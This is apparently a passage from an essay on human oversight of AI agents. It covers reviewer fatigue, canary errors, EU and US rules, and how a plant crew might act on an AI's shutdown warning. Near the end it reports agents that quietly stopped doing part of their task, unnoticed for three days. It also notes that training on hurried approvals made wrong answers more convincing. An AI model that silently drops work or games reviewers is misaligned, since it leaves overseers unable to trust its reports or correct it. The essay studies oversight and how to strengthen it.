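Most of this evidence shows that people check less, or think less, while they are using AI. The essay writers weren't overseeing anything, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone catches errors. A direct test would measure the same reviewers before and after months of overseeing agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the task by hand. Mitchell and colleagues don't describe such a test. The claim is plausible, given what other automation has done to operators' skills, but for AI agents it is still a hypothesis.

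They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Part of this loop is credible because Wen and colleagues found in an experiment that training on hurried reviewers' approval made wrong answers more convincing.

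#### Remedies

Some proposed remedies make reviewers think before they approve, such as having them record a judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation or say what evidence would change their mind. Others save reviewers' attention, such as giving the agent a fixed list of actions that need no approval or grouping related actions into a single review. Employers can also enforce breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the task without AI, and make sure nobody approves work they profit from.

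One of the most useful remedies is the *canary*, a known error planted among the reports to see whether the reviewer catches it. If one in 20 of an operator's checks is a canary and the operator sees 80 canaries over 20 shifts, catching 48 would put the detection rate at 60%, give or take about 11 percentage points. This estimate can replace the detection rate assumed in the review calculation, as long as the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Software has to withdraw each canary afterwards so that nobody acts on it.

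The remedies take up reviewers' time, which is already short. If reviewers spent one day in five working without AI, full review would need 25 people instead of 20. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that tracking how long people take over each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that there is early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

#### Three objections

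Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The first reply shows that overseeing agents is harder than judging search results, but not that people can't learn to do it. The second is stronger, because a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may soon be reviewing a different model.

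Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that a person still has to read the explanation, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

The third objection is that well-aligned AI won't need human oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on human preferences can't produce it if the people giving those preferences have stopped paying attention. This reply is persuasive about training on approval, but less so about methods that don't depend on a reviewer's attention, such as machine-checked proofs.

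### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state and remain aware of automation bias.

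Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Most systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

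An assistant at a power plant might not be covered. Whether an AI system is high-risk can depend on whether it is a "safety component", and the regulation's preamble excludes from that category systems whose provider intends them only to assist users or improve performance. A crew could still come to rely on such an assistant for safety decisions.

Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors the overseer must catch or a minimum time per decision, so regulators will have to judge whether 18 seconds per report counts as effective oversight. A warning about automation bias won't be enough, because it may change how readily the overseer rejects answers but doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

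The US rule for advanced reactors, 10 CFR Part 53, became final in 2026. According to Morrow and Hughes Green, it requires that a plant's design "must reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles" wherever people's work supports safety or emergency response. The depth of the regulator's review depends partly on whether the plant needs operators to bring an accident under control. Companies show that a design works by watching operators handle normal and abnormal events in realistic scenarios. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such tests of what people do.

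The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought regulators, plant operators and technologists together to discuss a hypothetical AI that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they concluded explainability alone is not enough for uses with higher safety consequences. They wanted several independent barriers, such as fixed rules or a physics model to corroborate the AI's output. This is expert opinion, but it is consistent with the medical study in which explanations did little to protect clinicians from biased advice.

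### More than accept or reject

Operators can usually do more than accept or reject a recommendation. Gaube and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, where AI can predict aircraft paths and recommend ways to avoid collisions. A recommendation may resolve one conflict but create another. The table lists the controller's options and shows how the same options apply when an AI recommends shutting down a power plant.

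| Air traffic controller | Plant operator |
|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation | Shuts the plant down |
| Overrides it and uses their own judgment | Keeps the plant running |
| Modifies it | Reduces power instead |
| Seeks verification from pilots, supervisors or ground staff | Sends a technician to inspect the equipment |
| Temporarily disables that AI function and works manually | Stops using the assistant's predictions for that equipment |
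| Escalates to technical support or logs the problem for later | Reports it to the plant's engineers |

Seeking verification is especially valuable because it lets the operator set two thresholds of doubt instead of one. They can accept an answer when they have little doubt, reject it when they have a lot, and verify only the cases in between.

When controllers log odd predictions, a supervisor who sees similar ones from several sectors can recognise a fault in the system, even though each may mean little to the controller who logged it. Engineers can also study which recommendations controllers rejected, then retrain the AI.

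All of these options require authority and time. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight in air traffic control can fail because controllers have too much to do, or because it is unclear whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible. Their account is a worked example rather than a study of controllers, so it doesn't show how often people would use each option.

### Three positions on one shutdown

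People disagree about when operators should act on answers they can't fully check. Some would act only on answers that people understand. Others would accept any answer that passes a sound check. Still others would rely on limiting the AI and being able to halt it, instead of judging each answer.

Suppose an assistant at a power plant predicts that a coolant pump will fail within two hours and recommends shutting down. The gauges look normal, and the prediction depends on a pattern across 40 sensors that nobody on the crew can interpret. A shutdown costs $1 million and a pump failure at full power costs $100 million, so shutting down is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 1%.

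The assistant can meet that standard even if most of its warnings are false. Suppose pumps fail like this once in ten years, and the assistant predicts 90% of the failures but gives a false warning in one of every 1,000 two-hour periods. In an average year the crew gets 4.4 false warnings and 0.09 true ones, so only 2% of warnings are right. Even so, obeying every warning costs about $4.5 million a year and prevents about $9 million of damage.

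#### Act only on answers people understand

People who understand an answer can notice when its reasons don't apply. For example, a crew member may know that a technician replaced one of the pump's sensors that morning, which would explain the strange pattern. Checking the AI's calculations wouldn't reveal this if the AI had no record of the replacement. Working through the reasons also gives the crew practice, which might slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

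Keeping the plant running is also a decision. If the crew ignores every warning it doesn't understand, it accepts a 2% chance of a $100 million failure each time to save $1 million. The position makes more sense if the crew takes the safer option by default and departs from it only when it understands why the riskier option is right.

People may not follow such a rule even if they agree with it. Stein describes simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not.

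#### Accept answers that pass sound checks

A sound check doesn't depend on the system's honesty, so people can accept the machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without reading it. If AI systems produce more correct answers than anyone can understand, people who insist on understanding every answer they accept would have to give up most of them.

No known method can check, with a guaranteed error rate, a prediction that a pump will fail within two hours. A physics model could support the prediction but would not provide that guarantee. Engineers can more easily check whether a particular shutdown procedure keeps temperature and pressure within safe limits. They could even prove that it does in a mathematical model of the plant, but the proof would apply to the real plant only to the extent that the model is accurate.

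The crew could then shut down safely without accepting the diagnosis. The same approach is much less useful if the assistant advises the crew to keep running despite an alarm, because the check would have to rule out every serious fault.

#### Rely on limits and the power to halt

With this approach, nobody has to evaluate each answer. Engineers set limits in advance, when they have time to think, and software enforces them faster than a person could. At the plant, automatic protection would shut down the reactor if temperature or pressure left the safe range, whatever the assistant recommended.

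OpenAI described similar safeguards for its own AI development in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. Its frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In 35 seconds, only about two more reports would appear in the example with 200 reports an hour, but a thousand agents each taking one action a second could take 35,000 more actions.

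The 35 seconds also start only when someone orders a shutdown. Manheim and Homewood list shutdown as a form of human control, but it depends on people recognising that they have lost control. When Anthropic's agents quietly stopped doing part of their task, three days passed before anyone opened the notebook that explained why. A faster halt would make almost no difference in a case like that.

Halting is also safe only if it leaves the system in a safe state. Controllers can't pause aircraft in flight, so air traffic services keep basic backup systems that let every plane land. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically within seconds of the first fault, but its fuel stayed hot enough to ruin the core once the cooling water was gone. Stopping the assistant at the plant would not protect the pump and would leave the crew without further warnings.

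Limits also help when each operator sees only part of the danger. If 20 plants used the same assistant and it made the same mistake at all of them, every crew could reasonably decide to shut down, and together they could cause a blackout. Requiring the grid operator's agreement before more than two plants shut down on the assistant's advice would prevent this, provided the rule never delayed the plants' automatic protection.

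For the single pump, the crew has two hours and doesn't need to choose one position in advance. It can send a technician to inspect the pump while the automatic protection stays on. If the inspection is inconclusive, the crew can shut the plant down using a procedure that engineers have already checked. It should then insist on understanding the warning before restarting, because each further hour of investigation costs only lost production, while wrongly accepting that the pump is sound could cost $100 million.
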